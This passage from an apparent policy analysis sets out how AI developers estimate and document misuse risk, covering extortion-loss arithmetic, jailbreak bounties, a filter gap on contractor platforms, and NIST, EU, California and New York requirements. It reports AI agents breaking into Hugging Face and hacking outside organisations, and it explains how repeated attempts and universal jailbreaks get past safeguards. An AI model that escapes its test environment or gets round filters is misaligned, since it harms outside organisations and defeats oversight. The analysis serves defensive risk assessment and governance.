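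A filter that blocks 80% of harmful requests may remove much more or much less than 80% of the harm. If a group needs only one answer and can make ten independent attempts, it will succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it needs thirty answers and loses its account at the first blocked request, it will almost never finish. Assessors therefore have to check the chain of tasks in the threat profile to see what the group needs from the model.

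How much risk remains after safeguards also depends on the actor. NIST suggests that basic restrictions and identity checks can keep out unsophisticated actors, and that developers should record how well they expect each safeguard to work against each type of actor. For cyber misuse, legitimate and malicious requests often look the same, so a developer may be unable to block all the harmful ones without obstructing security work. NIST also recommends monitoring each account's pattern of use over longer periods, though these patterns can be ambiguous too.

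### Tolerance and margin of safety

Suppose the developer tolerates $50 million a year in added losses from this threat profile. A residual risk of $26 million is within the tolerance. If the safeguards removed only 50% of the harm, $65 million would remain and the release would fail. The break-even point is

1 − 50/130 ≈ 62%,

so the assessors don't have to prove that the safeguards remove exactly 80%. They have to show that the true share is above 62%.

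They should also allow for error. NIST suggests a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the model may actually pose. Attackers keep learning about a model's capabilities and safeguards after release, and they have more time than any red team. NIST recommends a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. The developer in the example adds $15 million to its estimate. The resulting $41 million still passes, but the safeguards now have to remove at least 73% of the harm.

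The quantitative risk model shows how much protection this margin gives. Assuming independent errors, its 90% interval for the added loss ran from $65 million to $254 million. If the safeguards remove 80% of that loss, the upper end falls to $51 million. A developer that wanted to be 95% sure of staying within its tolerance would therefore narrowly reject the release, even if it were certain of the 80% figure. Choosing $15 million means accepting a chance of exceeding the tolerance that is somewhat higher than 5%.

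A developer can also promise a margin that it can't measure. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" in its capability tests, to allow for further growth in the models. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

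If a release fails, as it would with $65 million in harm remaining, NIST's options are to add safeguards, take more time to improve the estimate, or limit the deployment. If the developer launched only the chat app, with safeguards that remove half the harm, $25 million would remain and the release would pass even after adding the margin. But groups that planned to use the programming interface might switch to the app. If half of their expected harm moved with them, $42.5 million would remain, and the release would fail after adding the margin.

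A limited release also provides real-world evidence while the developer can still change its plans. For a downloadable model, the safety margin has to cover everything attackers might learn for as long as people use the model.

NIST says a company's tolerance may reflect its legal obligations, and that a developer may revise its plans if the expected benefits grow. That is reasonable, but a developer that raises its tolerance to $80 million just after estimating a residual risk of $65 million has no real limit. The developer should therefore set and date its tolerance before making the estimate. It also needs a combined tolerance across all its threat profiles, since ten profiles with a tolerance of $50 million each would permit $500 million in added losses.

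### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The $50 million tolerance is a risk threshold, which caps the estimated harm. Company frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which specify when a developer should add safeguards but not how much harm may remain afterwards.

Suppose a later model would add $400 million in losses without safeguards. It crosses the same capability threshold as the first model and gets the same safeguards, which again remove 80% of the added losses. The residual risk is $80 million, so the release complies with the capability rule but exceeds the risk limit. The residual risk could also triple without any change in the model if three times as many groups took up extortion.

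Capability thresholds are easier to apply than risk thresholds because testers can check them before release without estimating the number of attackers. A risk threshold requires that estimate and many others, including the value of lost sales. For novel weapons, the probabilities that thezvi quoted from Anthropic's August report span a 400-fold range, so a developer could put its estimate above or below almost any limit by choosing favourable assumptions.

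The two work best together. A developer can start with the amount of harm it will tolerate and calculate which model ability would cause more than that, as in the earlier example, where a $20 million limit became a particular benchmark task. It can then use the test for each release and recalculate the threshold when the number of attackers or the quality of the safeguards changes.

Anthropic combined capability thresholds with verbal risk ratings in its February 2026 report. It judged the risk low for each priority threat and concluded that continuing to develop and deploy its models passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The report gave no numerical limit, so readers can't calculate how much worse the risk would have to be to reverse that conclusion.

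### A release decision that others can check

For Practices 5.2 and 5.3, NIST asks developers to record each deployment's level of access and risk, and the basis for deciding that the risk was within tolerance. A developer could satisfy the last item with a single confident sentence, but the record below gives a reviewer more information.

| Item | Entry for the extortion example | What would count against it |
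|---|---|---|
| Risk without safeguards | $130 million a year more than with the groups' present tools | A trial in which the model helps much more or less than expected |
| Forms of access | Chat app, programming interface, vetted security firms | A product or set of users missing from the list |
| Effect of safeguards | 80% removed, based on four weeks of red-teaming | A red team with less skill or time than the groups |
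| Residual risk | $26 million | Evidence that blocked groups move to another product |
| Margin of safety | $15 million, for attackers' learning after release | Faster learning on earlier models |
| Tolerance | $50 million, set by the board before testing began | A change made after the results arrived |
| Decision | Release; reconsider if the safeguards remove less than 73% | Evidence of a lower share that led to no action |
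| Prediction | 113 successful attacks in the first year | Counts from insurers and police |

The prediction follows from the earlier estimates of 100 attacks a year without the model and 165 with it. If the safeguards prevent 80% of the additional 65, 13 additional attacks a year remain. Recording this number before release makes it harder for the developer to reinterpret the outcome later.

### Anthropic's argument for "very low but not negligible"

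In its February report, Anthropic gave this rating to the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to produce known chemical or biological weapons. It argued that even full access to its weaker models would add little risk. It could not rule out that its stronger models would help significantly, so the rating for those models depended on safeguards.

The central assumption is that a non-expert would need "substantial and persistent guidance" from the model. Anthropic expects a weapons project to take months and involve dozens of questions over weeks or longer. If so, the safeguards can be useful without stopping every harmful answer, as long as they prevent reliable help over a long period.

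A calculation shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose each dangerous request has a 10% chance of ending the person's access. Someone who needs 40 answers has only a 1.5% chance of getting them all (0.9⁴⁰), while someone who needs two has an 81% chance. The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, so it fails if one method defeats the safeguards every time. Anthropic therefore gives priority to "universal jailbreaks", methods of bypassing safeguards that work across a whole subject, particularly if they don't reduce the quality of the model's answers. It is less concerned about methods that work briefly or make the answers worse.

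Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for finding a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 people a month had taken part. As of February, it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since it introduced its upgraded filters in May 2025. Contractors who searched private forums and markets had also found none, though Anthropic acknowledged that they might not have reached the right places. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks that researchers reported privately, though more slowly than it had hoped.

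Anthropic had predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or 18 to 37 days over six months. The known record was better than this forecast, but the forecast didn't specify how the days would be distributed. Thirty-seven consecutive days would be much more useful to someone than the same number of scattered days, because they would provide weeks of continuous help.

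If the central assumption is wrong and a short exchange can provide substantial help, Anthropic says it would be less confident, but it still expects the safeguards to reduce the risk because its filters also target brief requests and limited testing suggests that many jailbreaks make the model less capable. In the calculation above, someone who needs only two answers would have a 1% chance of success if the filters stopped 90% of requests, compared with 81% if they stopped 10%. The argument would then depend on how well the filters stop individual answers, rather than on how quickly Anthropic notices and repairs a failure.

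Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments which rely on the importance of tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. If people can learn such work largely from written instructions, they may need less continuing help than Anthropic expects.

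One success in chemistry is limited evidence about biology, and it doesn't show how many others would fail. In the laboratory trial described earlier, most novices failed even with eight weeks of access to AI models. Assuming a months-long effort is therefore reasonable for beginners, at least with the models of mid-2025. The assumption is weaker for a trained biologist who lacks only one piece of information, so a threat profile with that actor needs its own argument.

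The February rating for novel weapons relied instead on the limited abilities of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had not extended its filters to all the relevant uses, partly because doing so could obstruct valuable research in the life sciences. An argument based on limited abilities weakens as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same.

### Eleven months without filters

In its February argument, Anthropic considered several ways an attacker might get sustained help, including through a trusted customer's exemption from the filters, but it overlooked the contractors who rate and test its models. The gap in its biological filters that Anthropic disclosed in August affected all traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

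A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so the usual reviewers never saw the traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers. Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have gotten work with one of them.

In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic had said it would treat a period of failed filters as similar to, but worse than, the availability of a universal jailbreak, and that it expected such periods to be rare. It also described regularly checking for consistency by sending identical test requests to its own service and two cloud platforms. Such checks can't find a failure on a platform missing from the list, so the list of access forms in a release record needs as much scrutiny as the estimates.

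After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people sent during the period. According to The Next Web, the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

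The review is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person. Finding no misuse in a sample of 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about 34 bad ones in the whole set. Dangerous questions would also have looked most ordinary in those exercises. Conversation length is weak evidence too, since the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, and many short conversations can add up to months of help. If Anthropic is wrong that people need sustained help, even a short conversation could matter.

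Anthropic now rates the February risk as "low", up from "very low but not negligible". It had assumed that its safeguards covered every important route to its models, then discovered that they didn't. No known harm prompted the correction, but Anthropic said the discovery led it to consider other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

An assessor can include that possibility before finding a gap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the extortion safeguards don't work at all on the programming interface. In that case, the interface's residual risk would rise from $14 million to $70 million, and the total to $82 million. The expected residual risk is

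0.9 × $26 million + 0.1 × $82 million = $31.6 million.

This is still within the tolerance, but the record should also include the one-in-ten chance of exceeding it. The commentator thezvi had expected Anthropic's mistakes to be at least as bad as those it disclosed, and regarded the August report as moderately good news. Someone who already allowed for such failures has less reason to raise their risk estimate than someone who assumed complete coverage.

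The same platforms had a second problem. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had used models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they could access included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without blocking filters for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the access route had been open for several weeks.

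### Correcting the estimate from observed misuse

The prediction of 113 successful extortion attacks can be compared with the outcome, as NIST recommends. NIST also tells developers to plan how cases of misuse will affect later releases.

Suppose that before release the assessors thought there was an 80% chance that the safeguards removed 80% of the harm and a 20% chance that they removed only 50%. The first case implies 113 attacks in the first year, and the second about 133. The expected residual risk was therefore about $34 million, or $49 million with the margin, just within the tolerance.

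Insurers and police then count 130 attacks. If the yearly number varies randomly around its expected value (a Poisson distribution), this result is about 3.3 times as likely with the weaker safeguards as with the stronger ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of weak safeguards rises from 20% to 45%, and the expected residual risk rises to $44 million. With the margin, it is $59 million, so the developer should strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

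The count could mislead if attacks increased for reasons unrelated to the model. If the number of attacks without the model had risen from 100 to 117, the total would have been 130 even with strong safeguards. The assessors can check for this by looking for similar increases in crimes where the model offers little help, and by examining individual cases to see how attackers used the model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases close to the extortion example. They involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. The details challenge several entries in the extortion profile:

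- The profile assumes that groups use ordinary paid accounts. One attacker used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks, so checks on new customers would not have identified the attacker.
- The profile treats skilled work inside the network as the main bottleneck. In one operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting access credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.
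- The loss estimate counts one company per attack. One breach of a software supplier gave the attackers data from roughly 200 of its customers.

In the second case, an AI agent does most of the work inside a network, which is one of the profile's triggers for revision. The original estimate assumed that the model saved 20% of the skilled members' time. If it saved half, each group could attempt 20 attacks a year instead of 12.5, and the marginal risk without safeguards would rise from $130 million to $328 million. Safeguards that removed 80% of that risk would leave $66 million, which is over the tolerance.

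But Anthropic chose unusual cases for its report, so they provide little evidence about how many attackers work this way. If only a tenth of the groups saved half their time and the rest saved 20%, the residual risk would be about $30 million. The assessors should revise the profile immediately, then look for evidence about frequency before changing the average for every group.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models during the period, and says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harm. The result is encouraging, but the safeguards may not explain it. Attackers may have found the older models good enough, Anthropic may have missed some activity, and the newer models were available for only part of the period.

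### What detected cases leave out

Anthropic said it had blocked each of the malicious activities it identified (Associated Press, 2026). This statement covers only known cases, and the number that went unnoticed is unknown. Twelve detected operations could mean 15 in total if the developer finds 80% of them, or 120 if it finds 10%. An increase in detected cases may also come from better detection rather than more misuse.

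Large enforcement figures have the same limitation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The company can ban accounts for breaking its commercial terms or its rules on supported regions, as well as for dangerous use, so the total isn't even a count of detected misuse of the kind a threat profile describes.

A lack of public reports of misuse is even harder to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic said that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons development (Zimmermann, 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*). Anthropic's report that month included biological misuse among its case studies. The earlier lack of published cases reflected what companies had disclosed and was not evidence that nobody was attempting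 such misuse.

A developer can estimate how much misuse it misses by testing its detection system, which NIST recommends doing periodically. If staff carry out 50 harmless imitations of extortion operations and the system detects 20, its detection rate is 40%. If the system had also detected 12 real cases, the estimated total would be 30. That estimate will be too low if real criminals hide their activity better than the staff do.

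Comparing two sources gives another estimate, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. If the developer detects 12 groups, the police identify 10 that used the model, and four groups appear on both lists, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

The method assumes that the two sources find groups independently. In practice, careless groups are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Neither method works well if the developer has no record of what people did. In February, Anthropic said it had given less priority to analysing biological conversations after they took place, because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on. That may be a sensible use of staff time, but it leaves less evidence about what the real-time filters miss.

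Even good detection leaves considerable uncertainty about the rarest and most severe threats. A developer that detects 40% of serious attempts would miss all of them about 8% of the time if there were five (0.6⁵), so finding none does not rule out five. Five more attempts at extortion would barely change the yearly estimate, but five serious attempts to build a biological weapon would require a new assessment.

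## What guidance and law require developers to document

A developer that had fully assessed the extortion groups would have a threat profile, a loss estimate, test results, a release record and a count of attacks to compare with its prediction. No single law or guideline requires it to keep all of these. US federal guidance describes nearly all of them but is voluntary. European law is binding on developers of the most capable models but lets them choose much of the method. California and New York mainly require developers to publish summaries.

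### NIST AI 800-1

Many of the steps described so far are based on NIST's misuse guidelines, NIST AI 800-1. NIST issued drafts in July 2024 and January 2025, and took comments on the second until 15 March 2025. There appears to be no final version. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the agency as processing comments since the comment period closed. NIST's web page for such documents, *Guidelines* (2024), offers only the second draft. NIST wrote both drafts under an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out.

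NIST's guidelines are voluntary, a word it added to the opening sentence in the second draft. A developer may use other practices, but NIST suggests documenting them in similar detail and explaining why they work at least as well. For each practice, NIST lists records that a developer can keep private or share. Objective 1, which covers anticipating misuse before training the model, has seven such records.

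| Practice | Record | Entry in the extortion example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Anticipate capabilities | The proxy models used for comparison, and their abilities that relate to misuse | The developer's previous model, and how well it guides someone through a network |
| 1.1 | The expected difference between the new model and the proxies | The new model can do more of the search without help |
| 1.2 Create threat profiles | The list of profiles | Extortion groups, sellers of network access, states that sabotage companies, novices working alone |
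| 1.2 | How the developer chose them and judged the coverage adequate | A grid of actors and harms, with a reason for each blank |
| 1.2 | A plan for updating the list | Triggers such as a case in which an AI agent did most of the work |
| 1.3 Assess the risk | One risk assessment for each profile | Yearly losses of $200 million without the model and $330 million with it |
| 1.3 | Past predictions compared with the actual impact of proxy models | Available once the model has been in use for a year |

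When the developer assesses its next model, the model in the example will serve as a proxy, and the last record will compare the 113 successful attacks predicted with the 130 counted. NIST asks for this comparison only if it is relevant and the information is accessible, so a developer that never asks insurers or the police for figures could leave it out.

The later objectives include testing the model, adding safeguards and monitoring for misuse. For capability tests, the developer records the tasks used for each threat profile, the results, a sample of the data, and enough detail for others to repeat the test. It also analyses how the tasks relate to the misuse and where that link is uncertain. For each red-team exercise, it records the goal, the team's expertise, time and level of access, and the team's interpretation of the outcome. The safeguard records include evidence that the safeguards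 work and the steps the developer will take if they prove inadequate. At release, the developer records the access and risk for each deployment and its basis for accepting that risk. After release, it describes how it monitors each distribution channel and who responds to incidents.

The one record NIST marks as internal covers known limitations of the tests and safeguards, deficiencies in the company's risk management, and errors in the company's disclosures. A reviewer would probably learn more from this record than from any other on the list, but a company's lawyers may be reluctant to have it written.

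In the first draft, NIST told developers to define a risk threshold for each threat profile and to document the thresholds they considered unacceptable to exceed. The second draft replaced this with a record of how the developer matches safeguards to capabilities. Under the first draft, the extortion developer would have recorded its $50 million tolerance in a separate entry. Under the second, the tolerance might appear only in the explanation of the release decision, which the developer writes after seeing the estimates. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) puts risk thresholds first among five requested changes.

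NIST also dropped a record of which experts had helped to develop the profiles, which would have shown a reviewer whether any of them knew about extortion. The first draft called for capability forecasts before development and measurements afterwards. The second instead calls for comparing predicted harm with actual harm, which is an improvement because it is closer to the purpose of an assessment, though the data are harder to get.

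In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for a mechanism to track misuse after deployment. In the second draft, NIST advises developers to define which events they will report, use a common format, and share verified reports with incident databases and other developers. The draft sets no reporting deadline and names no authority to receive the reports.

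### The EU code: from scenarios to acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act states developers' duties only briefly, so independent experts set out the details in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which has a chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement until then of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

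Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to meet the same legal duties in another way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Any of these other risks is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses.

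The extortion groups are a borderline case under the Code's cyber category. The category concerns "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which is a poor description of six people using rented malware. But it also includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors and scaling up attacks, and without safeguards the model in the example adds 65 successful attacks a year. A cautious signatory would write the scenario and explain in it why the risk does or doesn't qualify.

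For each risk, signatories develop "appropriate" scenarios, which Samwald and colleagues define only as scenarios in which the risk might materialise. Unlike NIST's profiles, these scenarios don't have to include an actor, a chain of tasks or a contribution from the model. Signatories then model the pathways to harm, using methods that are at least state of the art. (The Code calls this "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.) A threat profile written to NIST's recommendations would be a good starting point for both steps, whereas a one-sentence scenario would give signatories little information to use in the modelling.

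Signatories must next estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They can use numbers, ranges or words, and the Code's examples include a rating of "moderate" and a matrix cell that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. Such ratings can hide a hundredfold difference between two risks. The rule on estimation also doesn't mention a baseline. For extortion, one signatory could report total losses of $330 million and another the marginal losses of $130 million, and a regulator comparing them would have to notice that the two figures measure different things.

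The signatory must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It may add risk estimates to a tier's definition, but it can't rely on them alone. The Code therefore makes capability thresholds compulsory and risk thresholds, such as the $50 million tolerance, optional.

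The decision must include a safety margin in case the model's capabilities improve after the assessment, the tests failed to bring out its full ability, or someone gets around or disables the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must make it acceptable before proceeding. The signatory may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

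### The Framework and the Model Report

Signatories record this in two main documents. The first, the Safety and Security Framework, is the standing policy, which describes the tiers, the safeguards for each tier, who is responsible for the risks, and when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. That forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must include its assumptions.

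At least once a year after release, the signatory must assess whether the Framework will suit its models over the next 12 months and list any cases where it failed to follow the Framework, with the reasons. It must also give the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, the unredacted Framework and every update, each within five business days of approval.

A Model Report covers one model, or several if their assessments depend on one another. Signatories must normally submit it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it has already sent an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

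The full report contains the results of the risk modelling, the risk estimates, and all test results relevant to understanding the risks. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place ($26 million in the extortion example) to the risk from the fully elicited model ($130 million). The signatory must justify accepting the risk and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The release record for the extortion example already has such a condition, since the developer will reconsider if the safeguards remove less than 73% of the harm.

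For each relevant test, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can check how the signatory interpreted the score. If a model did something alarming in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five random samples would include none of those runs. The Office can ask for more samples, and the signatory must also include any run that materially affected its view of the risk.

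Signatories must update the report when something materially undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. Examples include a serious incident, new tools for the model, and evidence that the tests no longer reflect real use. The discovery that AI agents had done nearly all the work of an extortion operation would probably qualify. A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities haven't changed or a better model will replace it within a month.

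The Code (Samwald et al.) reduces these duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on simple, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must present no materially different scenario. The signatory can then skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary for that model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment itself, which prevents a long chain of comparisons in which no model was fully assessed. But a model released before the Code's publication can also serve as a reference, even if its developer never assessed it this way.

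### European incident deadlines

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. The clock starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement.

| Harm that the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
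| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers must report an incident if they reasonably suspect that the model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the planned response. Developers must provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

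An extortion attack that used the model could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer might have five days to report it. The developer would not have to report attacks it never linked to the model. To prevent wilful ignorance, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, as well as in their own data.

### Enforcement since August 2026

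Developers have had duties under this part of the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

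The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Mätzler had found supervision very cooperative before August, but the requests showed that the Office now expected developers to have their documentation ready.

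On 11 September, a spokesman also said that the Commission could use its strongest power in extreme cases and restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had acted outside their tests. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

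By October, the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. These incidents weren't misuse, since no person intended the harm, but the answer also matters for misuse because an employee or contractor could misuse a model that the company has never released. The Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release, but it can't extend the Act's scope.

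The Office's unit for evaluating models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They can read Model Reports and investigate a few thoroughly, but they can't repeat every developer's tests. The Office has added channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may reveal problems that a well-written report conceals.

### California and New York

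California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to large developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, applies safeguards, reviews them before deployment, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and handles incidents. It must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

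The law specifies the topics but leaves the content to the company. A developer can choose a high or low threshold, and breaks the law only if it ignores the one it chose. This gives companies a reason to promise less. The state could enforce a promise such as "We will red-team the safeguards for four weeks." Promising to "test the safeguards appropriately" is much safer for the company but tells readers almost nothing. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI depended on a specific promise to publish risk assessments.

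Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

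None of these documents has to include a threat profile or separate estimates of severity and likelihood. The extortion groups would probably not appear in them, because a single attack falls far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

The same cut-off limits which incidents developers must report. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Misuse qualifies as a critical safety incident mainly when a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm, or when someone has stolen or tampered with a model and people have been hurt. California would not require a report of an attack that cost a company $11 million, though a European signatory might have to report it within five days.

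A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be several hundred times that amount.

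New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought its coverage and contents close to those of California's law. The main difference for documentation is that developers must report safety incidents faster, within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators first passed would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, so the law mainly penalises developers for missing, late or false documents rather than for a dangerous release.

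The federal government has tried to override such laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

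### Duties that companies set themselves

Company policies fill some of the gaps in the state laws. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires each risk report to explain how its models' capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards relate to one another, and to state the remaining risk. The reports are due every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a new threshold. In December 2025, the company published a separate framework for complying with California law and described the scaling policy as voluntary. A reader who finds a broken promise therefore has to check which document contains it before concluding that the company broke the law.

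Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has reached a High or Critical capability threshold. If it has, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to safeguards, presents evidence that these work, and assesses the residual risk. An internal group of safety leaders reviews both reports and advises the executives who decide on release. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked category, and its reasons for deploying the model, with redactions where necessary.

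Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff prepare a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level. The safety case is a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate, and it must account for the likelihood and consequences of misuse. A governance body has to approve it before the model's general release.

With a capability trigger, specialists spend their time on the models that most need a full analysis. But if testers wrongly place a model below the threshold, nobody writes the document that might have revealed the mistake. Anthropic's fixed schedule avoids this problem but requires more writing, and the overall analysis can go out of date during the up to six months between updates.

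### Objections to the burden and the vagueness

Critics object that documentation rules take scarce specialists away from safety work. A large developer that releases a new model every two months in both Europe and California could have to produce six transparency reports, six Model Reports, four summaries on internal use and two framework reviews in a year. If it also followed Anthropic's schedule for risk reports, the total would be 20 to 22 documents, not counting any incident reports.

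However, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU Code and SB 53, which suggests that one document can cover a good part of both. Signatories to the Code may refer to reports they have already submitted and needn't repeat assessments that are still valid, and smaller companies may give less detail. Some of the Code's measures also had precedents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with commitments and practices that leading companies had already adopted voluntarily.

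The objection is fair where companies have to rewrite the same facts to fit different definitions, but it is weak for threat profiles, risk estimates and release records, because a developer needs those to make a sensible decision even if nobody else reads them.

Vagueness is the more serious problem. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the intended purpose, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice. Experts don't agree on the best way to model AI risk, so a signatory can defend almost any serious method. It might even try to defend an estimate that nobody could check, such as "criminals use the model for extortion; probability: likely; impact: moderate".

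Defenders of flexible wording reply that precise rules would quickly become obsolete. A law written in 2025 that named particular biology benchmarks would now require tests that can no longer rule out danger. The Code also requires signatories to keep a record of why they chose their methods and give it to the AI Office on request, so even weak choices are at least documented.

This argument is sound for tests, but it is a weak reason not to prescribe the parts of an assessment, because an actor, a chain of tasks, a baseline and a unit of harm won't become obsolete when the next model comes out. Regulators could require these four items and still leave the choice of method open.

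### The instruments compared

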